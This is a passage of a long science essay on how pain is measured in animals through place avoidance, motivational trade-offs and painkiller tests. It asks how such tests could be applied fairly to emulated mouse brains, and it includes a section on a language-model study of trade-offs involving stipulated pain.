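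Of 12 mice given six shocks of the same strength, seven froze more in the shock corridor, three froze more in the familiar one and two showed no difference. The mice had received water in the familiar corridor before, which might have made them keener to run there. Krishnan and colleagues therefore ran two more versions of the experiment in which both corridors were new, and the mice again froze more in the one with shocks.

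Only 46 of 79 mice in the 2023 study, and about 40% in the 2025 study, ran steadily enough to reach the experiment, so the results apply to mice that tolerate the apparatus. An emulation of a mouse that would have refused to run might well refuse too.

These experiments measure fear of a place rather than avoidance of it, because a mouse in a one-way corridor has nowhere else to go. The strength of that fear depends on more than the shock. When Ratigan and colleagues silenced a pathway from the thalamus to the hippocampus (the region that stores memories of places) in nine mice, freezing in the shock corridor rose by 58.5 points instead of 32.7. These mice had received no additional shocks, but someone who treated freezing as a pain score would have concluded that they had been hurt much more.

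### Goggles and air puffs

Newer equipment puts the displays in front of the mouse's eyes. The headset in *MouseGoggles* (Isaacson, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses two small round screens and lenses to cover 230 degrees of the mouse's field of view. Ten mice learned over five days to lick at a specific point on a virtual track. When the researchers withheld the reward, 46.3% of the licks fell in the reward zone and 28.6% in a comparison zone.

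Isaacson and colleagues also showed mice a dark disc that grew as if something were swooping down on them. Nearly all of the six or seven mice wearing goggles jumped or kicked the first time they saw it. None of the four or five mice that saw it on an ordinary projection screen startled immediately. The groups were small, but the result suggests that the quality of a virtual environment can determine whether an animal reacts to a threat. If an emulated mouse ignores a virtual danger, researchers should first check whether living mice react to the same images.

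Judák, Dobos and colleagues (2024) used another headset, *Moculus*, in an experiment closer to a place avoidance test. They punished mice with puffs of air in certain virtual zones, and the mice learned to leave them. The experiment shows that mice can learn to avoid a virtual place, but it provides little evidence about pain because an air puff is unpleasant rather than injurious.

A mouse can learn avoidance without a room. In *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*, head-fixed mice heard a tone and could prevent an air puff by running at least 5 centimetres before the tone ended. After three or four days, they typically avoided at least 60% of the puffs. The required distance then rose in steps of 5 centimetres, starting from 25, until the mouse had received six puffs in a row. The longest distance at which a mouse still avoided the puff measures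 how hard it will work to avoid it.

### What a virtual room leaves out

The brain responds somewhat differently to virtual and real rooms. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2013, Pascal Ravassard and colleagues found that about 45% of rats' place cells were active on a real track, compared with 20% on a virtual one. In a virtual room, a rat running in place sees its surroundings move, but its balance organs detect no movement, and the room has no smells or textures of its own.

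Better screens do not seem to solve this. Isaacson and colleagues found that 19% of the hippocampal cells they recorded with the goggles were place cells, about the same as with projectors. The goggles also cover some of the mouse's whiskers. *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement* reports that the place code in virtual reality depends on whether the mouse is engaged in what it is doing.

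A mouse in a virtual room retains enough of its place code to learn. Krishnan and colleagues found that place cells changed their preferred spots after the shocks and responded to narrower stretches of the corridor, as they do in mice that move freely. But learning may be weaker or fade sooner in a virtual room, so researchers should compare an emulated mouse with living mice in the same virtual room, not with living mice in a real box.

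### From a living brain to an emulated one

The experiments on living mice support the fairly narrow claim that a mouse brain can link a memory of harm to a place that exists only on a screen. Avoidance of a room therefore isn't meaningless just because the room is virtual.

These experiments can't show that virtual harm would work in the same way, because real shocks acted on nociceptors in a real tail, and a living brain learned from them. The looming disc came closest to simulated harm, but it is a threat rather than an injury. Whether a modelled injury would produce a teaching signal in an emulated brain depends on the model. No experiment on living mice can show whether the emulation would feel anything.

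The experiments are still useful as a template. An embodied emulation with plasticity, working senses and modelled nociceptors could run along the same virtual corridor as the living mice and receive the same number of shocks. A faithful emulation should slow down on its first lap the next day, and its fear should fade over the following days without shocks.

The treadmill test could also be adapted for a brain-only emulation, because the only measurement used to move the virtual corridor is the mouse's speed. If the emulation includes the brainstem regions that start and stop walking, a researcher could read the command to run, convert it into a speed and move the picture to match. The harmful input could go through the trigeminal nerve, as in the grimace test. Place learning could then be tested by command readout, provided the emulation has plasticity and simulated vision.

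Copying the emulated animal would make the result easier to interpret. A researcher could hurt one copy in the first corridor and another in the second, then test both copies in each corridor. Because the copies start out identical, they share any original dislike of stripes or triangles. If each copy slows down only in the corridor where it was hurt, the difference must come from what it learned there.

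## Trading pain against food and other needs

In a place test, the animal gives up very little by staying out of the room where it was hurt. In other experiments, avoiding the harmful stimulus means giving up a reward. A hungry mouse may walk over a hot floor to reach food, but turn back if the floor gets hotter or the food gets worse. This is a motivational trade-off, in which the animal accepts a harmful stimulus more readily when the reward is larger or the stimulus is milder.

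In *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, Brown and Birch (2025) reserve the term "motivational trade-off" for choices in which the animal itself balances its motives. Some behavior that looks like a trade-off probably doesn't qualify. Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars, have to leave one patch of caterpillars at some point and look for another. In some species, the probability of leaving depends on how many caterpillars the wasp has met. Natural selection shaped this rule to work well on average, but the wasp itself probably doesn't balance any motives when it follows the rule.

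### A common scale of value

An animal deciding whether to risk a burn to get food needs some way of comparing the two. In the 1980s and 1990s, Michel Cabanac and colleagues argued that animals compare options by how good or bad they feel. In one of their experiments, which Brown and Birch describe, thirsty rats went through a tunnel to reach a drink, and the researchers varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness. Rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness. The pattern was smooth enough that the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at an untested combination.

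An invented example shows the pattern to look for. Suppose a mouse must cross a heated strip to reach sugar water, and that

share of trials in which it crosses = 1 / (1 + e^(H − S))

where H is the cost of the heat and S is the value of the sugar. Let H be 0, 2 and 4 at the three temperatures in the table, and let S be 1, 2 and 3 for weak, medium and strong sugar water.

| Sugar water (all figures invented) | Strip at 30°C | Strip at 46°C | Strip at 50°C |
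|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Medium | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Strong | 95% | 73% | 27% |

The mouse crosses less often as the strip gets hotter (across every row) and more often as the sugar gets stronger (down every column). It crosses in 27% of trials both for weak sugar at 46°C and for strong sugar at 50°C, so the stronger sugar makes up for four extra degrees.

A mouse with numb paws would cross equally often at every temperature. A mouse that always jumped back from a strip at 46°C or above would have zeros in the last two columns, however sweet the drink was. Neither mouse is making a trade-off, and an experimenter has to vary both the heat and the sugar to distinguish them from a mouse that is.

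### Hermit crabs and their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. According to Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, each crab received ten shocks of 8 volts, 20 seconds apart. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left shells of the preferred species.

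Most of the crabs stayed in their shells, but the shocks affected their behavior for longer than a reflex would have lasted. When the researchers offered these crabs a new shell 20 seconds after the last shock, they approached it sooner than unshocked crabs did, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in.

In another experiment, the same two researchers raised the voltage until the crab left its shell. Crabs in the preferred shells left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in the less preferred ones at 14.99. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* adds that the kind of shell didn't affect the voltage at which crabs first flinched. This is good evidence that the crabs flinched by reflex but decided when to leave.

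The smell of a predator also makes shocked crabs less likely to leave their shells. In *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs* (2016), 41% of crabs left when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it smelled of another animal or had a neutral smell, and 95% when it had no added smell. But the crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups. If they were weighing the shock against the danger, the predator's smell should have raised that voltage. The design may have hidden this difference, because the shocks stopped at 25 volts and any crab that would have left only at a higher voltage counted as staying.

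### Bumblebees and hot feeders

The crabs that left their shells were responding to a shock they had just felt. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees could make a trade-off from memory. Each bee could visit one pair of feeders with 40% sugar solution and a second pair with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each pair had its own colour. All four feeders started at room temperature, and the researchers then heated the first pair to 55°C.

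The bees' share of feeding at the heated feeders fell from 0.5 to 0.3 when the alternatives were just as sweet, but they fed at the heated feeders more often when the alternatives were less sweet. In the key result, the sweetness of the alternatives affected the bees' choices more when the 40% feeders were hot than when they were cool (P = 0.039, 32 bees).

That is only just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and every bee went through the cool stage first, so habit may have influenced the later choices. The evidence for memory is stronger. Bees can't detect the strength of unscented sugar solution without tasting it, yet the average number of landings without feeding fell from 2.45 on the first trip to 1.09 on the last. They had apparently learned which feeders to skip. Brown and Birch report a follow-up in which ten bees showed the same pattern of choices when all the feeders were empty.

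### Rats and sharp pins

In *Mechanical Conflict System*, Harte, Meyers and colleagues (2016) built a test for rats that uses no food. A rat starts in a brightly lit box, which rats dislike, and can reach a dark box by walking over 500 sharp steel pins. The pins press into the paws without puncturing them. The researchers raised the pins by up to 4 millimetres and timed how long the rat took to leave the light, stopping at 20 seconds.

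Seven healthy rats took 1.6 seconds on average to leave with the pins lowered and 10.2 seconds with the pins at 4 millimetres. Seven rats with threads tied loosely around the sciatic nerve took 4.3 and 16.9 seconds. The painkillers pregabalin and morphine made injured rats leave sooner when the pins were at 3 millimetres.

Morphine had the opposite effect on healthy rats, which took 6.6 seconds longer to leave at the same height. Harte and colleagues suggest the drug made the bright light less frightening. A trade-off depends on both motives, so a drug, an injury or a modelling error can change the result without changing the pain.

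Harte and colleagues varied the pins but not the light, which is like filling in one row of the sugar table. They cite much older experiments that varied the competing motive, hunger. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach food, and hungrier rats would endure stronger shocks.

### Can three neurons make a trade-off?

Each number in the sugar table is one quantity minus another, converted into a percentage. A very small circuit could do this calculation, and the roundworm *C. elegans* seems to have one. Brown and Birch describe experiments in which worms had to cross a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose to reach a smell that usually means food. More worms crossed when the smell was stronger or the barrier weaker, and hungry worms crossed more readily.

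Researchers have traced the circuit behind some of these choices. A few sensory neurons detect the smell and others detect the barrier. Their signals meet in a neuron that combines the input for going forward with the input for turning back. Some of these decisions need only three neurons. Unless three neurons can feel pain, the pattern in the table can occur without pain.

Brown and Birch reply that the mechanism behind a trade-off matters more than the pattern of behaviour. They see no sign that the worm forms a representation of food or danger, because the chemicals themselves attract or repel it. A hermit crab uses sight, touch and memory to judge a shell's size, weight, colour and fit, and balances the shell's quality against a shock. Bees choose a feeder by its colour before they have felt the heat or tasted the sugar. Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence of feeling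 when it combines several senses, draws on memory and involves a representation of the world. They say the trade-offs in crabs, bees and rats are some evidence of feeling but far from conclusive.

Their reply shows why the worm is a weak case, but it doesn't show that the richer abilities require feeling. The brain also combines information unconsciously, for instance to control posture. Brown and Birch acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone has tested if people can make trade-offs just as well without conscious experience. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* similarly argues that Cabanac's theory offers an explanation of how animals choose but doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

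Pain may also not help with these decisions at all. In an earlier commentary, Brown argued that pain captures attention and so makes it harder to consider anything else. Someone who has just stubbed a toe can't easily weigh the pain against missing a train. If Brown is right, an animal in severe pain might make worse trade-offs than one in mild pain, and a disorderly table would not show that the animal felt nothing. Brown and Birch suggest that pain may disrupt deliberation but still drive a faster, more primitive kind of choice.

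### Language models that trade points for less pain

Trade-offs can also appear in a system that has no body. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had nine language models play a text game. The model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 to score that many points, and its goal was to score as many as possible. The researchers also told the model that choosing 3 would bring a moment of pain. They rated the pain from 1 to 10 in one version and described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", in another. They ran each prompt 50 times.

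When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and mostly gave up the point once the pain passed a threshold. Each step up in pain multiplied the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose 3 by about 0.06. For example, if it chose 3 in 91% of runs at one level, it would do so in about 38% at the next.

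Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 did not make this trade-off and avoided the pain however mild it was. Safety training may explain this in Gemini. PaLM 2 had no such training, but its controls for limiting toxic output may have had a similar effect. Command R+ made a trade-off on the verbal scale, but went back to taking the points when the pain became "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suggest that it had failed to rank the words correctly.

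The models had no nociceptors, and nothing happened to them when they chose 3. They had learned from human writing, in which people give up small gains to avoid severe pain, so they could have copied the pattern. Keeling and colleagues say the experiment does not test whether the models feel anything. They think the results suggest that some models represent how strongly pain motivates people, which need not mean that pain motivates the models.

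*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examines where inside a language model information about pain and pleasure affects its choice, and whether changing that information changes the choice. Researchers could study an emulated mouse the same way. If its circuits come from a mouse's biology, it can't have learned these trade-offs from human writing, but a circuit as simple as the worm's might still produce them.

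### Hunger in an emulated mouse

An emulated mouse has no reason to cross a hot floor for sugar unless it wants the sugar. In a living mouse, much of that motivation depends on the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that receives information about the body's state. Hormones from the stomach and fat signal how much energy the mouse has, and cells that respond to the saltiness of the blood help produce thirst.

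A modeller could supply these signals by giving the simulated body a store of energy that falls as the mouse moves and rises when it eats. Alternatively, the modeller could leave out the stomach and fat and set the signals to the hypothalamus by hand.

Setting them by hand is enough for a short test, but it distorts the results of a long one. Suppose that strong sugar water has a value of S = 4 × h, where h is the empty fraction of the mouse's energy store. A mouse whose store is three-quarters empty has an S of 3 and crosses the 46°C strip in 73% of trials, as in the table. Once it has drunk enough that the store is only a quarter empty, S falls to 1 and it crosses in 27%. If the experimenter leaves the hunger signal fixed, the mouse will keep crossing in 73% of trials however much it drinks, and an observer might conclude that the heat barely bothers it.

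The simulated rat and mouse bodies described earlier would need an energy store to avoid this. Training penalizes the virtual rat's control networks for using too much energy, but this doesn't make the trained rat hungry. A realistic test would also need fatigue, because a living mouse may refuse to cross when its legs are tired, while a simulated mouse with tireless muscles would keep going.

Hunger can also change the pain signal itself. Gibbons and colleagues note that the brain's ability to reduce nociception could help a hungry, injured animal keep fighting its prey. A hungry mouse might therefore cross the strip because the heat hurts less, rather than because the sugar is worth more. A researcher could distinguish these explanations in an emulation by running a hungry copy and a well-fed copy over the same strip and comparing the signals from their spinal cords. If the signals are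 equally strong but the hungry copy crosses more often, the brain must be weighing the heat against the sugar differently.

A connectome alone may not capture this effect. In the worm, a feedback loop uses a slow chemical signal, tyramine, to strengthen the response to the harmful barrier, and hunger seems to work partly by interrupting that loop. A worm model with the right wiring but no tyramine might cross the barrier equally often whether hungry or full.

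### Tests that need less

Pain can also be traded against needs other than food. In the test that Harte and colleagues designed, a mouse has to walk over pins to escape bright light. To take this test, an emulated mouse would need working eyes, a mouse's dislike of bright light, legs, and paws with pressure-sensitive nociceptors. The researcher would have to vary both the brightness and the height of the pins.

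An emulation needs plasticity only if the animal has to choose from memory, as the bees did. With fixed connections, it could still trade off a smell against heat that it senses at the same time. That would be closer to what the worm does, and so weaker evidence of feeling. The full sugar test works in an embodied emulation if someone adds hunger signals, taste and heat-sensing skin, plus plasticity for any version that relies on memory. As with limping and place avoidance, we would learn little about a mouse's brain from the result if a programmer had simply chosen the values of the sugar and the heat.

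A brain-only emulation could take a pain test that uses the face instead of one that requires walking across a strip. *Preclinical orofacial pain assays and measures and chronic primary orofacial pain research* describes an apparatus in which a rodent has to press its face against thin wires to lick sweetened milk. Taste and facial pain signals both enter the brain through the brainstem, which also contains the motor neurons for the tongue. A researcher could therefore read the command to lick and activate the taste and trigeminal pain fibres each time it occurs. Repeating this with different levels of sweetness, pain and hunger would fill in the table by command readout, with licks in place of crossings.

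## Painkillers: drug reversal and self-administration

A drug reversal test checks whether a painkiller removes a sign of pain. For example, a rat that gives up sweetened milk because the wires hurt its face should drink more of it after a dose of morphine. In a self-administration test, animals can take the drug themselves, and researchers compare how much injured and healthy animals take. A drug can reverse a sign of pain without the animal noticing the drug, but to medicate itself, an animal usually has to learn that a particular food, drink or lever brings relief. Self-administration tests therefore need plasticity, as the place tests do.

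### When a drug removes the sign

Broilers, chickens bred for meat, often go lame. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), birds that were not lame got through an obstacle course in about 11 seconds whether they received carprofen (an anti-inflammatory painkiller), salt water or only handling. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without carprofen and 18 seconds with it. The drug therefore removed about 70% of the lame birds' delay relative to the other birds, and it did so without making every chicken faster.

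However, *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* points out that anti-inflammatory drugs could improve a lame bird's walking by reducing inflammation without relieving any pain. A less swollen joint bends more easily. Morphine is less open to this objection because it acts mainly on nerve cells, but it can make an animal drowsy, which is easy to mistake for pain relief in tests such as the hot-plate test.

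Painkillers can also change how healthy animals behave. *Subcutaneous and orally self-administered high-dose carprofen shows favorable pharmacokinetic and tolerability profiles* reports that carprofen had some effect on the cage behaviours that researchers use as signs of pain in mice. Some uninjured mice should therefore get the drug too.

Comparing several drugs and several signs is a more demanding test, because a faithful emulation should reproduce the drugs' failures as well as their successes. Li and colleagues report that opioids often suppress both phases of the formalin response, while drugs that act outside the brain and spinal cord mainly reduce the second phase. In Mogil's nerve-injured mice, morphine restored the touch threshold but did not cure the limp.

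### Lame chickens that choose their feed

*Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury 2000) trained lame and sound broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one containing carprofen, and then offered both at once. In the first study, which compared several concentrations, blood levels of carprofen rose in proportion to how much the birds ate, and lame birds walked better on larger doses. In the second, which used one concentration, lame birds chose significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed it ate.

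That last result fits the idea that the birds were treating their own pain, but it may not be reliable. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance* gives Danbury's dose as 4 mg/kg and notes that Siegel and colleagues failed to replicate the finding in 2011. It also cites a study of laying hens in which carprofen had an effect only at 30 mg/kg or more. If broilers need that much, Danbury's birds got little pain relief from which they could learn to choose the drug, although their improved walking suggests that it had some effect. *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* adds that the birds ate different amounts and that the severity of a bird's lameness varied during the study.

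Freire, Glatz and Hinch (2008), in *Self-administration of an analgesic does not alleviate pain in beak trimmed chickens*, used carprofen in 80 young hens whose beaks had been trimmed at one day old. The negative result is hard to interpret because a hen in pain could fail the test by not learning which feed helps. A drug in food takes time to work, so the bird has to connect the feed's colour with relief that comes well after the meal.

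### Arthritic rats and fentanyl

*"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reports that rodents usually prefer a sweet drink to one containing a painkiller, but drink more of the painkiller when they have an inflamed joint or paw. The most thorough experiment of this kind is *Opiate self-administration as a measure of chronic nociceptive pain in arthritic rats* (Colpaert, 2001). Rats with arthritis drank up to 3.4 g a day of a solution containing 0.008 mg/ml of the opioid fentanyl, while healthy rats drank 0.5 g. Intake rose and fell with the pain, peaking in the third and fourth weeks of the disease.

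Fentanyl is pleasant and addictive as well as pain-relieving, so Colpaert tested why the arthritic rats were drinking it. A steady infusion of dexamethasone, a steroid that suppressed the arthritis, cut their intake by 65%, to about the level of healthy rats. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cut intake by 55% in arthritic rats but had no effect in healthy ones. Colpaert concluded that the arthritic rats drank fentanyl to relieve pain.

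The dexamethasone result is the stronger of the two, because healthy rats drank so little that naloxone could hardly reduce their intake. The conclusion fits less well with what happened when Colpaert infused fentanyl continuously, which should have given the rats less reason to drink it. Their intake fell as the infusion rose from 0.04 to 0.16 mg a day, but levelled off at 0.31 mg, when they still drank 47% as much as controls. That infusion supplied more than ten times as much fentanyl as 3.4 g of the solution. The infusions reduced drinking only at doses that made healthy rats dependent on the drug, so dependence is hard to rule out in this part of the experiment.

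### Lever pressing after a nerve injury

In *Opioid self-administration in the nerve-injured rat* (2007), Martin, Kim and colleagues tied off two spinal nerves in half of their rats, then let all the rats give themselves heroin, morphine, fentanyl, hydromorphone or methadone through a tube in a vein. Low doses were less rewarding to the injured rats than to the uninjured ones. The injured rats kept taking a drug only at doses that also made their paws less sensitive to touch, and how fast they took it was related to how long that effect lasted.

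Martin and colleagues also injected clonidine or adenosine around the spinal cord. Both drugs reversed the oversensitivity to touch, but only clonidine reduced the injured rats' heroin intake. This matches the place preference results, in which injured rats preferred the place paired with clonidine but showed no preference for the place paired with adenosine. The results of these two different choice tests suggest that clonidine relieves something the von Frey test does not measure.

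*Involvement of the Lateral Amygdala in the Antiallodynic and Reinforcing Effects*, a 2011 follow-up by Martin, Buechler and colleagues, gave rats 60 micrograms of heroin per kilogram for every two presses of a lever, in four-hour sessions. Injured rats took 5.0 doses an hour and rats with sham surgery took 5.8, so intake alone would not have shown which rats were injured. The researchers then injected a long-lasting blocker into the lateral amygdala, which reduced μ-opioid receptor activity there by about 60%. The injured rats nearly doubled their intake, to 9.9 doses an hour, while the sham group's increase to 6.7 was not significant.

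Injured rats probably took more heroin because each dose now relieved them less. But the blocker weakened heroin's effect on the paw for up to four days and changed the rats' intake for up to 14, which is odd if that explanation is right. Blocking receptors also raised intake here but lowered it in Colpaert's rats. A partial block may lead an animal to take more to compensate, while a fuller block may leave it with no reason to take any. Anyone who plans to use a blocker in an emulation needs to predict beforehand whether it will raise or lower intake.

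In some other experiments, injured animals did not take more opioids. Burgess, Traynor and Jutkiewicz, in *The effects of chronic neuropathic pain on the self-administration*, trained rats to take fentanyl, then cut branches of the sciatic nerve in some of them. Intake fell after surgery in both the injured rats and the sham group, recovered by the ninth day, and did not differ between the groups over four weeks. In *Cannabidiol reduces oxycodone self-administration while preserving its analgesic efficacy* (2026), ten nerve-injured rats took as much oxycodone as 11 controls. Wade, Krumenacher and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of Chronic Pain on Fentanyl Self-Administration in Mice*, found that mice with one of three kinds of lasting pain took less fentanyl or none, although they would still work for food.

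Barattini, Montanari and colleagues (2023) found, in *Chronic inflammatory pain promotes place preference for fentanyl in male rats*, that inflammation made male rats prefer a room where they had received fentanyl but didn't change how much fentanyl rats gave themselves.

This disagreement has several possible explanations. Opioids work less well on nerve injuries than on inflammation, and healthy rats take them for pleasure, which can hide any extra that injured rats take for relief. Some of the injured animals may also be in little pain. Negus, Marsh and Townsend (2021), in *Resistance of Food-Maintained Operant Responding to Mechanical Punishment in Rats*, note that the usual rat models of inflammation and nerve injury often produce only weak evidence of impaired function. Higher intake that disappears when the disease is treated, as in Colpaert's rats, is good evidence of ongoing pain,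 but injured animals that take no more than healthy ones may still be in pain.

### What morphine does to a neuron

Morphine, heroin and fentanyl relieve pain mainly through the μ-opioid receptor, a protein on the surface of certain neurons. The body's own opioids, such as endorphins, act on the same receptor. A drug that activates this receptor causes two changes inside the cell.

One of morphine's effects occurs at the end of the axon, where the neuron passes its signal on. An arriving pulse normally opens calcium channels, and the calcium that enters triggers the release of transmitter. Morphine makes these channels harder to open, so the neuron releases less transmitter. C fibres have μ receptors on their endings in the dorsal horn, which is one reason morphine weakens pain signals before they leave the spinal cord.

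The other change is in the cells that receive signals. Morphine opens their potassium channels, potassium flows out, and the cell's voltage moves further from its firing threshold.

A detailed neuron model can include both changes. Let C be the concentration of morphine and K the concentration that activates half of the receptors. The active share of receptors is then

R = C / (C + K)

The modeller multiplies the calcium current at the axon ending by (1 − aR), where a is the drug's greatest possible effect. At many synapses, release varies with roughly the fourth power of the calcium that enters. If R is 0.5 and a is 0.6, the calcium current falls to 70% of normal and release falls to 0.7⁴, or 24%. (These numbers are invented, like those in the next example.)

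For the receiving cell, the modeller adds a potassium current,

I = g × R × (V − E)

where V is the cell's voltage, g is the conductance with every receptor active, and E is the voltage towards which potassium pulls the cell. Suppose that the cell rests at −65 mV, has a conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS) at rest, and fires at −50 mV. If morphine adds 5 nS of potassium conductance and E is −90 mV, the resting voltage drops to −73.3 mV. The open channels also let some of the incoming current leak away, so each input now moves the voltage only two-thirds as far.

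Many large brain models, including the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, use much simpler neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, with no calcium or potassium channels. The nearest equivalent to morphine in these models is to multiply the strength of the cell's outgoing connections by 0.24 and feed a constant negative current into any cell that has opioid receptors. The table compares the two approaches, with the negative current set to give the same resting voltage of −73.3 mV.

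| Input current | No morphine | Morphine, detailed model | Morphine, simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 picoamps | Reaches −45 mV and fires | Reaches −60 mV, silent | Reaches −53.3 mV, silent |
| 250 picoamps | Reaches −40 mV and fires | Reaches −56.7 mV, silent | Reaches −48.3 mV and fires |

The simple version leaves out the leak, so it gives the right answer for the weaker input but the wrong one for the stronger. An emulated mouse built this way might seem to get relief from a light touch but not from a burn. A modeller could add a leak to the simple neuron, but would still have to get the figure of 0.24 from somewhere else, because the neuron has no calcium channels.

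### Which neurons have the receptors

Better equations help only if the modeller knows which cells to apply them to. A connectome comes from electron microscope images, which show the shapes of neurons and the synapses between them but do not normally show whether a given synapse has μ receptors. Two neurons with similar wiring may respond differently to morphine.

Putting an emulation's opioid receptors on the wrong cells can reverse the drug's effect. According to Martin and colleagues (2011), opioids in the amygdala quiet inhibitory neurons that run from its basolateral part to its central nucleus. This frees the central nucleus to activate a brainstem pathway that suppresses pain. If a modeller put the receptors on the cells of the central nucleus, morphine would shut down that pathway instead of releasing it.

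Some of the necessary data exist, because researchers have mapped μ receptors by region for decades. Martin and colleagues list several regions with many μ receptors, including some involved in reward (the nucleus accumbens, ventral tegmental area and prefrontal cortex) and some involved in pain relief (the periaqueductal gray, anterior cingulate cortex and dorsal raphe). To measure how active the receptors were, they treated brain slices 20 micrometres thick with an opioid and a radioactive marker. This method shows how strongly a region responds, but not which neurons in it respond.

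Genetic atlases of the mouse brain record which cell types express *Oprm1*, the gene for the μ receptor, so a modeller who can match each neuron in the connectome to a type could assign receptors accordingly. But gene activity in the cell body doesn't show where on the neuron the receptors end up, which matters because morphine reduces transmitter release at axon endings and opens potassium channels at the cell body. Mice bred with fluorescent μ receptors help to locate them, though a complete map for every synapse seems a long way off. Brain scans with radioactive opioids can locate receptors in living macaques, but only to within a few millimetres.

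Carprofen blocks the enzymes that make prostaglandins in damaged tissue, so it has nothing to act on in an emulation without tissue chemistry. Morphine is therefore a better first drug to test in an emulated animal.

### A painkiller that works by definition

A modeller could imitate a painkiller by turning the pain signal down. Suppose an emulated mouse flinches 20 times a minute when its injured paw sends 10 pulses per second, and its flinching is proportional to the pulse rate. If "morphine" is a line of code that multiplies the pulse rate by 0.3, the mouse flinches 6 times a minute after the drug. A plot of these results would look like a successful drug trial, but the modeller chose the 70% reduction when writing the code. The same line would also reduce the response of a spinal cord with no brain attached, or of a thermostat wired to the same input.

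If an emulated painkiller simply scales down the signal from the paw, it acts as a nerve block, and the test can only show that flinching depends on that signal. A researcher can learn the same thing by silencing the nociceptors, as in the limping experiment. In a genuine reversal test, the drug acts on receptors throughout the nervous system, and its effect on behaviour isn't specified in advance. For example, morphine doesn't reduce the formalin response in decerebrate rats, so it should also fail to reduce it in an emulation that lacks a forebrain. Scaling the input would reduce the response with or without a forebrain.

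In a self-administration test, it is less of a problem that a simulated painkiller simply turns down the pain signal. Suppose an emulated mouse can press a lever that silences its injured nerve for ten minutes. The modeller has programmed the relief, but the mouse still has to learn what the lever does and keep going back to it. A nerve block isn't pleasant in itself, so an uninjured mouse should ignore the lever. This avoids the confusion between relief and pleasure that affects opioid experiments in rats. The test becomes circular if the modeller also adds a rule that rewards the mouse whenever the pain signal falls.

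### A fair test

A fair drug reversal test in an emulation could go like this:

1. Fix the drug model first. The strength of each effect should come from recordings of single neurons exposed to morphine, and the receptors from the atlases. The researcher should not adjust either after seeing the behaviour, since almost any sign will vanish at a high enough dose.
2. Run four copies from the same saved state, with and without the injury and with and without the drug. The uninjured copy on morphine shows what the drug does when there is no pain to relieve.
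3. Give another injured copy a sedative, modelled as a drug that strengthens inhibition across the brain. If the sedative removes the sign as well as morphine does, the sign can't distinguish relief from drowsiness.
4. Add naloxone to the copy on morphine. Naloxone competes for the same receptors, so the active share becomes R = C / (C + K(1 + N/K_N)), where N is the concentration of naloxone and K_N measures how tightly it binds (a lower value means tighter). If R was 0.5 and N is nine times K_N, R falls to 0.09 and the sign should come back. If it doesn't, the simulated morphine is working through something other than its receptor.
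5. Hide which copy is which from the people who score the behaviour. This matters in a simulation too, since the trainees in the GrimACE study disagreed with the expert about which drug regime left mice in pain.

In the self-administration test, the drug should be released only when the animal acts, such as by pressing a lever or licking a spout, and a second injured copy should receive the same doses at the same times whatever it does. If the first copy presses more than the second, it has learned that pressing delivers the drug, but if both press equally often, the drug has probably just made them more active. The model also needs μ receptors in the reward regions, or its uninjured copies will be less interested in heroin than living rats are, which will exaggerate the effect of injury.

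Both tests work in an embodied emulation that includes a drug model and a receptor map, though self-administration also requires plasticity. Researchers could also run both tests on a brain-only emulation with a face injury by reading its motor commands. The reversal test would measure whether the drug reduces commands to grimace, and in the self-administration test each command to lick would release a dose. A brain-only emulation would miss morphine's effect on the spinal cord, so comparing its results with those from living animals with a sore paw would not be fair.

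### Virtual painkillers for virtual mice

The philosopher Anders Sandberg has proposed giving emulated animals painkillers for ethical reasons, not to measure pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) suggests judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer, and there is no easy way to prove it. He therefore recommends assuming that emulated animals might be as conscious as the originals, which may mean giving them virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the model. He had also proposed virtual painkillers for virtual mice in a New York talk described in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*

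A virtual painkiller protects the animal only if it acts on whatever produces the pain. A drug model that silenced the facial nucleus would stop the grimace but might change nothing else, including the pain. Blocking the nociceptors is safer, but people can have pain after a stroke without any nociception, and an error in a modelled brain might cause pain in a similar way. Sandberg's precaution therefore depends on the same evidence as the reversal test, and a painkiller that has been shown to reverse only one sign of pain is a weak safeguard.

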